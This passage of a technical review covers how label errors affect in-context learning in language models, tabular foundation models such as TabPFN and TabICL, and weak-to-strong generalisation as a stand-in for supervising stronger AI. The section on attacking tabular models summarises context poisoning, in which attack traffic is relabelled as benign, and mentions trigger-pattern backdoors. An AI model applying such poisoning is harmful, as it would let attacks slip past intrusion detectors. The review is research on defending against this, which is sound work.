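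They then looked for the attention heads responsible. (An attention head is a small unit that moves information from some words in the input to others.) "Vulnerability heads" concentrate their attention on particular positions and change their output a lot when the example there is wrong, and most of them lie in early and middle layers. "Susceptible heads" lie in late layers, and a single wrong example makes them favour the correct operator much less. Masking a few of these heads (5, 8 or 10) made the models more accurate on corrupted prompts:

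| Relative gain in accuracy | Best result, vulnerability heads | Best result, susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% | −0.9% to −4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9% | 1.9% | −0.4% to −4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 4.3% | −0.7% to −4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 2.0% | −0.9% to −4.9% |

The gain of over 10% given in the paper's summary holds for two models at their best setting. The gains are relative, so an 11% gain would take a model from 60% accuracy to about 67%. Masking random heads made results slightly worse, which is good evidence that the chosen heads contribute to the failure. But masking the chosen heads typically leaves most of the loss from a wrong example in place. Masking heads identified on the invented words also raised accuracy in operator induction by 3.8% on average, so some of the late heads have the same effect in both tasks.

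### Random wrong pairs do less harm than a rival rule

*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also tested rules that only the examples define, but found far more tolerance of wrong examples. The tasks were simple operations, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the first item of a list, and each prompt had 15 demonstrations. With a 7-billion-parameter coding model, accuracy barely changed until about 40% of them were wrong, and then dropped quickly. Six wrong demonstrations out of fifteen lowered accuracy less than one out of eight could in operator induction.

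The number of demonstrations may explain some of this difference, but the kind of error probably explains more. Jiang and colleagues' wrong pairs were unrelated to one another and fitted no other rule, so together they gave no evidence for an alternative. The wrong sums fitted an operator that the prompt had listed as a possibility, so each one was evidence for that operator. Paired errors hurt prototype classifiers more than symmetric errors do for a similar reason.

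Jiang and colleagues also measured how well the model's layers kept the tasks apart. They divided the scatter of internal states within a task by the distance between tasks. This ratio falls and then rises from early to late layers, and it is lowest at the layer where the model represents the task most compactly. Wrong pairs raised the ratio at every layer. With up to 40% wrong pairs, its minimum stayed below 1, so the tasks were still distinguishable. Accuracy began to fall at about the share of wrong pairs where the tasks could no longer be distinguished.

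### Correct examples can also mislead

A fall in accuracy after changing the demonstrations does not prove that wrong labels caused it. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film-review sentences to reverse their sentiment and changed the labels to match, so each edited example was still correct. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" with the label "positive" would become "I can't say…" with the label "negative".

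With all 32 demonstrations edited this way, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. The models may have learned to reverse sentiment from the many negations in the prompt. To check whether the edits had simply confused the models about the task, Qiu and colleagues replaced the edited sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", and accuracy fell only slightly.

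The edits had almost no effect on the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models. On logic problems of medium difficulty, where the edits added distracting facts and shuffled the premises, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 72.9% to 68.1%, while Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 92.1% to 91.7%.

An experiment on label errors must therefore keep the demonstrations' texts the same and change only the labels, as Min et al. and Jiao et al. did. This is harder with natural errors. The items that annotators mislabel might mislead a model even when labelled correctly, so experiments on natural errors need a relabelled dataset too.

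### Position in the prompt

The effect of a wrong example depends on its position in the prompt. In the letter and list tasks, Jiang and colleagues found that a wrong example hurt more when it came late than when it came early. It disturbed the model's summary of the task most at the next example, and the disturbance faded as more correct examples followed. When the wrong example comes just before the query, no correct examples follow it to reduce its effect.

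This order effect does not hold for every model. Qiu and colleagues put their edited film-review sentences in different parts of the prompt, with these accuracies when 24 of the 32 demonstrations were edited:

| Place of the edited examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| First 24 | 81.1% | 83.4% | 89.8% |
| Middle 24 | 74.8% | 95.9% | 93.5% |
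| Last 24 | 77.6% | 97.1% | 95.4% |

Edited examples at the start of the prompt did the most harm to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and those at the end did almost none. Llama-2-7B tended the opposite way, although at this number of edits the middle was the worst position. These examples were correct, so the pattern for wrong labels may differ, but the advice to put doubtful examples first looks unsafe to follow without testing it on the model in question. Jiao and colleagues also found that losses varied by position. Masking vulnerability heads reduced the variance between positions by 12% to 23%, so those heads account for some of the effect but not most of it.

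### A small in-context classifier worked out by hand

Language models are too complicated for exact predictions about the effect of wrong labels, but such predictions are possible for a much simpler in-context predictor. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, trained a simplified linear transformer on artificial two-class tasks. In each task, the two classes are clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at opposite points at distance R from the origin. The prompt has n = 20 labelled points and a query. The predictor multiplies each labelled point by its label (+1 or −1), averages the results and compares the average with the query through a single matrix learned from many such tasks. This is close to the class-average rule described earlier.

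If the matrix treats all directions equally, a query's score has a mean of (1 − 2η)R² in favour of the right class. Its standard deviation is roughly √(d/n), plus smaller terms. With 20% of the labels wrong and 1,500 dimensions, the distance R decides the outcome:

- At R = 1.35, the mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation 8.7, so the score picks the right class about 55% of the time.
- At R = 8.97, the mean is 48 and the standard deviation 10, so it is almost always right.

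Accordingly, the trained predictor scored about 50% in the first case and 80% in the second. The maximum was 80% because a fifth of the labels used for scoring were wrong too.

In the second case, when the queries were the prompt's own points, the predictor also reproduced 99% of their given labels, including the wrong ones. Each point contributes about d/n = 75 to its own score in favour of its given label, which outweighs the 48 from the class pattern. The predictor still classifies new queries correctly, so this is benign overfitting inside a prompt. It requires clearly separated classes.

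Chandrupatla and colleagues also report good accuracy on new tasks with 40% of the prompt labels flipped, but this cannot be right if the prompts contained that many errors. With 20 labels, at least half would be wrong in about a quarter of tasks, and no method could then tell from the prompt which class is which. The best possible accuracy is therefore about 81%. The test prompts in that experiment probably had correct labels.

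### What can be done about it

Developers often choose demonstrations for each query from a larger labelled pool, usually the examples most similar to the query. Choosing by similarity does not filter out wrong labels. If 20% of the pool's labels are wrong and the errors are unrelated to similarity, a prompt with eight examples contains at least one wrong label 83% of the time.

Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, added a second score to similarity. An influence function estimates how much a labelled example would raise or lower a model's error on a set of validation items (a later section explains the method). Because this takes a lot of computation in a large language model, they trained a small model, RoBERTa, on the pool and used it to estimate each example's influence. They rescaled influence and similarity to run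 from 0 to 1 and ranked the examples by a weighted average of the two. Another version first removes the examples that look mislabelled and then selects by similarity.

Llama-2-13b-chat was more accurate with the weighted average than with similarity alone on four two-class text tasks with 20% of the pool's labels flipped. The method needs a pool large enough to train a small model and validation items with reliable labels, and someone with only eight examples in total has neither. It could also favour wrong labels if the pool and the validation items share a consistent pattern of errors.

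Adding demonstrations helps only if most of the new ones are correct, as Wang and colleagues found in tests of small models. For familiar tasks, meaningful label words are an easy safeguard, because "positive" and "negative" let the model use what it already knows, unlike "foo" and "bar".

For a task that the model may already know, a developer can also run the queries without examples. On the harder logic problems in the study by Qiu and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3% without examples and 85.9% with eight correct ones, so there was no reason to include examples that might be wrong. When the model can learn the rule only from the examples, the developer has to include them, but someone who knows the rule can check all eight labels by hand.

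## How do in-context predictors for tables cope with mislabelled rows?

A table predictor such as TabPFN or TabICL works somewhat like a language model with demonstrations in its prompt. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the labels of the other rows in one pass, without changing its parameters. Unlike a language model, it is usually pretrained only on artificial tables, so how it treats a label that does not fit the other rows depends largely on what those tables contained.

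### Pretraining on artificial tables

Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, describe how they made about 35 million such tables:

1. Draw a random graph of variables, whose arrows show which variables depend on which.
2. Give each variable a random function of the variables that point to it, such as a small neural network or a set of decision trees.
3. Feed random numbers through the graph, one set per row, and pick some of the results as columns and one as the label.
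4. Hide the labels of some rows, show the model the rest, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability it gave to the hidden labels.

TabPFN's second version, TabPFNv2, was pretrained on about 130 million similar tables. *TabPFN*, by Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), explains the result as approximate Bayesian inference. The best predictor in step 4 weights every rule that could have produced the labelled rows by how often similar rules appeared in pretraining and by how well the rule fits those rows.

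### Why noisy tables can teach tolerance

Suppose a query is next to a row labelled B, in a region where all the other rows are labelled A. Either the row is mislabelled, or a real boundary puts both it and the query in class B. If such boundaries occur 5% of the time and 1% of labels are wrong, the probability of a real boundary is 84%. If 20% of labels are wrong, the probability of a label error is 83%. The same rows therefore lead to opposite predictions, depending on the label error rate the predictor learned in training.

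If the pretraining tables had a range of error rates, the model can also estimate the rate from the new table. Suppose it considers only two rates, 1% and 20%, equally likely at first, and a tenth of the other labels do not fit those of similar rows. With 100 other rows, the odds are about 48,000 to 1 in favour of 20%. With ten, they are only about 3 to 1. The model can therefore estimate the error rate well from a large table, but with a small one it has to rely mostly on the rates that were typical in pretraining.

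TabICLv2's artificial tables contain noise from two sources. Some variables that influence the label do not appear as columns, so a label that depends on them can look wrong given the visible columns. In some tables, the procedure also draws each label at random from class probabilities, which range from almost certain to almost even. A filter then removes tables on which a simple tree model cannot beat a constant guess, so tables with completely random labels should be rare. Neither source imitates a careless annotator by flipping labels. Qu and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian noise to the variables, as TabPFNv2's developers had, but it made a negligible difference on ordinary benchmarks. They did not test this on mislabelled tables.

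The hidden labels in step 4 are as noisy as the visible ones, so the model learns to predict the recorded label, which may be wrong. By the formula given earlier for symmetric errors, even a clear-cut row in a two-class table with 30% errors should get a probability of only 70%. Anyone who uses the probabilities, and not just the predicted class, has to invert the formula to recover the probability of the true label.

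This explanation for the models' tolerance of wrong labels is plausible but largely untested. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, offer a version of it as a hypothesis and note that a proper test would require pretraining comparable models on different artificial data. Zhang and colleagues report that TabPFN's pretraining tables are not public.

### Simulations with thousands of rows

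Zhang and colleagues compared TabPFNv2 with nearest-neighbour voting and linear discriminant analysis on two artificial two-class problems with five features. They flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels at random, tested on 10,000 correctly labelled rows and repeated each setting 1,000 times. With correct training labels, TabPFN matched the best possible classifier when given more than 2,000 training rows. With 30% of the labels wrong, it nearly matched that classifier when given 5,000 or more. TabPFN was also more accurate than both other methods when the training labels were correct.

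In the first problem, 90% of the items belong to one class and both classes are normally distributed, the case discriminant analysis is designed for. But symmetric label errors misplace its boundary when the classes differ in size. In the second problem, the boundary is a circle, which a linear method cannot fit, and even the best classifier is wrong about 20% of the time. Nearest-neighbour voting coped fairly well with this problem when few labels were wrong.

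TabPFN still worked with 40% of labels wrong, but on small training sets it did much worse than with 30% wrong. The earlier rule of thumb for two classes may explain this, since it treats 5,000 rows as equivalent to about 800 correctly labelled ones at 30% errors but only 200 at 40%.

Hu and Ghelichi examined TabPFN's attention as they raised the share of wrong labels from zero to 35%. Their artificial table had 6,000 rows and 16 features, only two of which were related to the label. Performance did not visibly fall, and the model's attention stayed mostly on the two useful features. At 35%, the attention pattern in an early layer changed somewhat, which they interpret as the model relying less on unreliable labels.

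That interpretation goes further than the evidence. The attention maps average each column's attention over all rows, so they cannot show whether the model discounted the mislabelled ones. The performance measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not reveal probabilities shrinking towards one half. The task was also fairly easy, since by the same rule of thumb 6,000 rows with 35% errors are equivalent to about 540 correct ones, which is plenty for two useful features.

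Both studies flipped labels evenly and at random, an error pattern that a model pretrained on noisy tables should handle easily. Zhang and colleagues also found that TabPFN did much worse than ordinary least squares on a linear regression task in which all 100 features matter equally, however many rows it had. They suspect that pretraining included few such tables. A kind of label error that was rare in pretraining could cause a similar failure that more data would not fix, but their simulations did not test one.

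### A vote and a class average

Simple rules come close to reproducing the predictions of two of these models, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* by Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026). The rule for TabPFNv2 is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the model's attention in one late layer. Its probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's own on 49 datasets. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the final internal vectors of each class's rows and gives a query the class with the nearest average. It reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the full model. TabPFNv2 therefore resembles nearest-neighbour voting and TabICLv2 resembles a prototype classifier, but both use a learned measure of similarity.

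Under the voting rule, a query often depends heavily on a single row, because the largest attention weight in that late layer averages 0.925. If that row's label is wrong 30% of the time, a plain vote should often fail, yet TabPFN came close to the best possible accuracy. Perhaps the layer's six attention heads attend to different rows, or attention spreads out when labels conflict. Biloš and colleagues tested the voting rule on tables with their original labels, so it is not known whether either explanation is right.

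They then flipped labels in chosen places and refitted two ordinary methods to the same wrong labels. One was XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, and the other a tuned neural network. The averages cover 24 datasets:

| | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with original labels | 88.2% | 88.8% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Points lost, central rows flipped | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
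| Points lost, rows near the class boundary flipped | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Biloš and colleagues conclude that models which vote or average are especially sensitive to errors in central rows, those closest on average to the rest of the table, because these models lost more than the neural network did. The support is weak, since the difference is about a point or less, the confidence intervals overlap, and XGBoost lost more than either table model. The comparison with XGBoost is more useful. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 started ahead of it and lost less in both tests. In a larger run on all 49 datasets, flipping the labels of central rows took TabPFNv2 from 85.4% to 82.8% and XGBoost from 82.8% to 78.2%.

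### Random labels and boosted trees

In a more conventional test, Qu and colleagues took the six two-class datasets in a standard benchmark that were easiest to predict, and replaced between 0% and 50% of the training labels with random ones. TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5, a newer version of TabPFN trained further on real tables, tended to lose less performance than tree-based methods.

If the two classes were equally likely, replacing 50% of the labels made only about 25% of all labels wrong. The score was again AUC. CatBoost, one of the tree methods, chose when to stop training by its score on held-out training rows, which also included wrong labels. This is fairly realistic, but a user with some checked labels might get better results from trees.

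Trees built in sequence are vulnerable to mislabelled rows. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and a mislabelled row counts as an error until some tree fits its wrong label. A random forest, which averages many independently built trees, should be less affected.

### Attacks relabelled as harmless

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested label errors in one direction only. Their context had 2,000 rows of network traffic, half benign and half attacks, and they relabelled some of the attack rows as benign. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 correctly labelled test rows, averaged over five trials, with standard deviations at the highest relabelling rate.

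| Dataset and share relabelled | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, 5% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| CIC-IDS2017, 10% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| CIC-IDS2017, 20% | 98.9% ± 0.3 | 88.2% ± 7.3 |
| N-BaIoT, 20% | 99.6% ± 0.1 | 86.9% ± 6.1 |

TabICL's large standard deviation means that some draws of wrong labels did far more damage than others. With only five trials, its average on the first dataset is uncertain by about three points either way, but the gap to TabPFN-2.5 is over ten points and appears on both datasets, so it is probably real. The meaning of "20%" is less clear. The paper describes it as a share of the attack rows, which would be 200 wrong labels. But for another attack in the same experiments, it calculates the share over all 2,000 rows, which would be 400 wrong labels, or 40% of the attack rows.

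The class-average account may explain TabICL's drop. If 200 attack rows are mislabelled as benign alongside 1,000 harmless ones, they make up a sixth of the "benign" average and shift the boundary, as wrong labels do with prototypes. A vote, by contrast, changes only if most of the weight falls on mislabelled rows. This explanation is tentative, because TabICLv2 lost slightly less than TabPFNv2 when Biloš and colleagues flipped labels. Overall accuracy also does not show which mistakes increased, and in intrusion detection a missed attack usually matters more than a false alarm.

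Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost on the correct labels, to check that the damage to the other two models came through their context. Its steady accuracy of 99.8% therefore does not show that it tolerates wrong labels. Plain relabelling is the milder threat, since an attacker who plants rows with a shared trigger pattern can make the model misclassify chosen items while its ordinary accuracy stays high.

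### Below a few hundred rows

Almost all of this evidence comes from tables far larger than a support set. The simulations give their clearest results at 5,000 and 6,000 rows, and the intrusion study used 2,000. Biloš and colleagues included some smaller tables, including one with 625 rows, but averaged the results with those from the other tables.

Qu and colleagues compared nine methods on very small tables, without adding label errors. They cut 101 two-class datasets down to 16 labelled rows each and ranked the methods by AUC. RealTabPFN-2.5 had the best average rank (4.00), followed by TabICLv2 (4.11) and two methods that average many trees (4.49 and 4.91). XGBoost (6.57) and CatBoost (6.76) ranked much lower. TabICLv2 did well even though its pretraining tables all had at least 300 labelled rows. On nine other classification tasks, it averaged 51.5% accuracy with eight rows, 58.6% with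 16 and 65.9% with 64. The language model Claude Opus 4.6, which read the rows as text, was slightly more accurate than TabICLv2 with eight rows (53.6%) and less accurate with more rows.

In a two-class task, 16 labels with 20% errors are about as useful as six correct ones. Halving the number of rows from 16 to eight lowered TabICLv2's score by about seven points, so as a rough guess, 20% errors could lower it by at least that much even if the model handled them as well as possible. It may handle them worse, because ten or twenty rows provide little evidence of the error rate and the model was never trained on tables that small.

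The most useful missing experiment would draw 10 to 300 rows from a table, flip a known number of labels, and give the same labels to TabPFN, TabICL, a random forest and a simple linear classifier. It should include one-sided errors and errors concentrated on ambiguous rows, which the random flips in most of these studies leave out. It should also cover TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, which are newer than the versions tested here. The in-context models would run quickly, since TabICLv2 takes about a second per table on a fast graphics processor, or under three hours for 10,000 support sets.

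## What changes when labels come from a weaker model or a cheap annotator?

A small model or a hurried annotator can label many more items than an expert for the same money, but their mistakes tend to recur for the same reasons. Suppose a small model judges film reviews by counting positive words. It gets most reviews right but labels nearly every sarcastic one "positive". Random errors at the same rate would average out as the number of examples grows, but ten times as many labels from this model would include ten times as many sarcastic reviews with the same wrong label.

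Researchers call such labels weak labels. Their source is the weak supervisor (or teacher), and the model that learns from them is the student. The errors are input-dependent, in the sense used earlier. The harm they do also depends on the student, which can copy a mistake only if it can learn the mistake's pattern. For example, a student that already separates praise from sarcasm may learn "positive means praise" more easily than the supervisor's actual rule.

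### A student that outperforms its supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that strong models regularly do better than the weaker models that label their training data. Their interest was in how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and a small model stood in for the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, let it label new items, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels and called the result the strong ceiling. The score is the performance gap recovered,

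(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

which is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if the weak labels did as well as correct ones. In one test, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supplied ImageNet labels and was 56.6% accurate. A linear probe on the features of DINO, a newer model pretrained without labels, learned from them and reached 64.2%. With correct labels it reached 74.9%, so the student recovered 42% of the gap.

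In the main experiments, the models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. The results varied with the task:

- On 22 two-class language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny, and the largest students often recovered over 50%.
- On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors.
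- On predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they recovered about 10%.

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found that a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. Some of that agreement must have been on wrong answers, because they can't both be right more often than the supervisor is. Larger students copied fewer of the errors, although they had more capacity to memorise them.

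Copying also got worse as training went on. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often began to fall before it had seen the whole training set once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 more points of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels. Using the score on weak labels to decide when to stop gave only about a third of the benefit. The theorem by Chen and colleagues supporting the use of mislabelled validation data does not apply here, because it assumes that errors depend only on an item's class.

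In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues got no improvement from generalised cross-entropy or LoRA, remedies designed for random errors. On the language tasks, they did get an improvement from a loss that can favour the student's prediction over the supervisor's label. The training target is a mixture of the weak label, with weight 1 − α, and the student's own yes-or-no prediction, with weight α. At α = 0.75, if the weak label is 90% "yes" and the student predicts "no", the target is 22.5% "yes". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made small students slightly worse, probably because their own predictions deserved less weight.

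Burns and colleagues warn that the task may have been easy for the students. Their pretraining text contained plenty of human work on similar tasks, so the weak labels only had to bring out what the students had already learned. The ImageNet test eases this concern somewhat because DINO was pretrained without labels for any classification task.

### Inherited and filtered error

For a linear student, we can work out exactly which errors it copies. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) builds on earlier theory for a single supervisor. Let f(x) be the correct score for item x and g = f + e the supervisor's score, where e is the supervisor's error. The student fits a linear function of fixed features to g by least squares, with unlimited weak labels. For any function h, |h|² is the average of h(x)² over all items.

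Any function can be split into a part that the student's features can express and a remainder at right angles to everything they can express. Call the parts "in" and "out":

1. The supervisor's scores are f_in + f_out + e_in + e_out.
2. Least squares finds the closest function that the features can express, so the student learns f_in + e_in.
3. The student's error is what it learned minus the correct score, e_in − f_out.
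4. The two terms are at right angles, so the student's average squared error is |e_in|² + |f_out|².
5. The supervisor's is |e_in|² + |e_out|².

The student reproduces e_in, the part of the supervisor's error that its features can express, and filters out e_out, the part they cannot. It also misses f_out, the part of the truth that its features cannot express, so it beats the supervisor exactly when |e_out|² is larger than |f_out|². A strong student whose features suit the task has an f_out near zero. In this model, such a student can hardly do worse than its supervisor, and any supervisor error it cannot express lowers its own error relative to the supervisor's.

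Li and Cai give an example with two supervisors whose errors average 5. Here |f_out|² is 2.

| | Supervisor's error | Where the error lies | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, supervisor A | 8 | out | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Case 1, supervisor B | 2 | in | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Case 1, average | 5 | | 3 |
| Case 2, supervisor A | 8 | in | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| Case 2, supervisor B | 2 | out | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Case 2, average | 5 | | 6 |

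In the first case, the supervisor with four times the error trains the better student, so choosing the more accurate supervisor would be a mistake. How often this happens with real supervisors is unknown. In a simulation by Li and Cai, supervisors' ranking by accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with their ranking by value to the student when errors pointed equally in all directions, and 0.34 when the errors had structure.

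The clean split holds only for plain least squares. A ridge penalty shrinks the student's predictions, so a supervisor's error can help by offsetting the shrinkage. For example, if the penalty halves every prediction and the correct score is 1, the student predicts 0.5 when trained on correct labels and 1 when trained on a supervisor's labels of 2.

The bigger assumption is that labels are unlimited. With only 25 weak labels, chance variation adds to the student's error through the label weights described earlier. The network in the experiment by Oh and colleagues surpassed its weaker teacher with 2,000 labels but not with 75. At the other extreme, Burns and colleagues point out that a network that can express any function, if fine-tuned to convergence on unlimited data, copies its supervisor, including its errors. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) constructs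 cases between these extremes in which the weak labels look almost like random guesses and the student could imitate them perfectly, yet it still classifies new items well because it has so many weak labels.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Li and Cai prove that comparing the supervisor's and student's predictions, even on many unlabelled items, cannot in general show which case holds. In their counterexample, each item has three independent traits u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor's score is 2u + z + v. The student's features include u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z.

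Suppose the correct score is u/2 + v. The supervisor's error is then 1.5u + z, with an average square of 3.25. The student's error is 1.5u + z − v, with an average square of 4.25, so the student is worse than the supervisor. Now suppose the correct score is −u/2 − v instead. The supervisor's average squared error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the student is better. Both models' predictions on every item, and everything else that can be computed without correct labels, are the same in both cases.

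Adding more supervisors and checking where they agree does not solve the problem, because disagreement shows how their errors differ but does not reveal a mistake they all make.

A few correct labels do solve it. If s is the student's score, its improvement over the supervisor equals

|g|² − |s|² − 2 · average of f·(g − s).

Unlabelled items are enough to compute the first two terms. The last term depends on correct scores, but only through one average. In the example, g − s is v, and one correct label distinguishes the two worlds, because the correct score times v is positive in the first and negative in the second. Noisy labels or a narrower margin increase the number of labels needed, which is proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of the margin.

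The number of correct labels needed does not depend on how many features the student has, so this takes far fewer of them than training on them would. The same holds for choosing how to weight several supervisors. With m supervisors and n correct labels, the expected excess in squared error over the best weighting is at most (m − 1)·v/n, where v bounds the average squared label. For five supervisors and 40 correct labels, that bound is a tenth of v. These theorems cover squared loss and linear students, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. For a fine-tuned language model, they are more a guide to what to measure than a guarantee.

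### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Those correct labels come out of the same budget as the weak ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide that budget in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. A good label cost one unit, and a weak label usually cost a tenth of a unit. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Llama-3 with 8 billion. The student trained first on weak labels and then on good labels for other items. Examples held out for early stopping counted towards the budget, but the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak model did not. Leaving them out is fair if the weak model stands in for a cheap annotator, but it understates the cost of weak labels if a developer has to train the weak model.

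Averaged over five two-class tasks, weak labels alone were best for budgets up to 64 units, a mixture of weak and good labels was best around 256 to 512 units, and good labels alone were best from about 1,024 units. The next table shows the best accuracy found within each budget for three of these tasks. Guessing would give 50%.

| Budget in units | 5 | 17 | 65 | 257 | 1,025 | 4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
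| Fine-tuning | – | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning with two weak examples in each prompt | – | 63% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning, good labels spent on the most uncertain items | – | 60% | 70% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Prompt with weak examples, no training | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Weak share of labels in the best mix (first row) | – | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |

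With a budget of 257 units, a mix with 90% weak labels has roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, so the money is split about evenly between the two. At 1,025 units, the best mix still contains weak labels, but they account for only about 4% of the budget. The standard deviations over three runs are mostly one to three points, about the size of many of the differences between methods.

By the earlier rule for random errors, ten labels with 20% errors are worth 3.6 correct ones at any budget. If the weak labels' errors had been random, one kind of label would therefore have been the better choice at every budget. The switch to good labels as the budget grew is what we would expect if the student inherits errors from the weak supervisor. Extra weak labels reduce chance variation, but they don't remove the errors that the student can learn, and past some point only correct labels reduce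 those. With a better weak supervisor, Qwen-1.5 with 4 billion parameters, there was less reason to mix the two kinds of label because weak labels alone gave better results.

Mallen and Belrose also put examples into the prompt during fine-tuning and varied which labels were weak. Weak labels among the fine-tuning examples clearly lowered accuracy, while weak labels among the prompt's examples made little difference. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that a model mostly learns the format from its demonstrations when it already understands the task. But when Burns and colleagues prompted their models with five examples and no fine-tuning, weak labels did worse than correct ones. All of these experiments used familiar kinds of question, but when a rule exists only in the prompt, a single wrong example can lower accuracy a lot, as described earlier.

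The budgets probably don't carry over to newer models. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 256 to 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but they brought out most of it in the 70-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten good labels, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose could not find any budget at which weak labels were worth buying. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The 58% for prompting alone is also a poor guide to current models, since Burns and colleagues had already found that prompting catches up with fine-tuning as models grow. The order of the three regimes seems more likely to last, though the thresholds will probably fall.

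### Checking old labels or collecting new ones

Mallen and Belrose always used good labels on new items, so their results don't show whether the expert should recheck weak labels instead. For two classes, the rule for random errors gives a rough answer. A new label from the same cheap source is worth (1 − 2η)² of a correct one. Checking an old label raises its value from that to 1, a gain of 1 − (1 − 2η)² = 4η(1 − η), provided the learner gives checked labels more weight than unchecked ones.

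| Error rate η | Value of one more cheap label | Value of checking one old label | Price at which both are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.19 | a check costs 0.23 cheap labels |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.84 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 24 |

If checking a label costs the same as buying another cheap one, checking becomes the better choice once about 15% of labels are wrong. But the expert could also label a new item, which adds the value of one correct label, so rechecking makes sense only if items are scarce or a check is quicker than labelling from scratch. At 20% errors, a check would have to take less than 64% of the time needed to label a new item.

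The gain per check also differs between groups of items. In the document collection that Larson and Leach audited, checking a letter gains about fourteen times as much as checking a résumé, according to the same formula, which is only approximate with 16 classes.

The table overstates the value of new labels from weak supervisors. These supervisors repeat the same learnable mistakes, so the value of new labels falls towards zero as the set grows, while checks keep their value. The choice of what to check therefore matters. The third row of the table of budgets shows one method, which uses good labels on the items the student is least sure about after training on weak ones. It gained about two points at 257 units and nothing elsewhere. A student that has learned a consistent mistake will be confident about it, so this method would tend to miss the most damaging errors. Checking some items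 at random guards against that and also provides the correct labels needed to compare the student with its supervisor.

### When to trust a weak label

A cheaper option is to predict which weak labels are right. The supervisor's confidence is an obvious signal but a limited one. Burns and colleagues trained only on the 5% to 20% of items in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70% to 80%.

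Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked at the student instead. They trained it to estimate the probability that it can answer a given question, using a different dataset with known answers. Where the estimate was above 0.8, the student trained on its own answer. Elsewhere it used the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The student was Qwen-14B, with labels from GPT-2:

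| Two-class accuracy | Science questions (SciQ) | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Reading comprehension (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student, all weak labels | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Student, confidence loss of Burns and colleagues | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Student, selective labels | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Student, correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

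The selective method was best on all three datasets, but on BoolQ it recovered only 15% of the gap, and the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor. With a better supervisor (Qwen-1.8B, 79% to 84% accurate), the selective method beat plain fine-tuning by about 2.5 points on each dataset.

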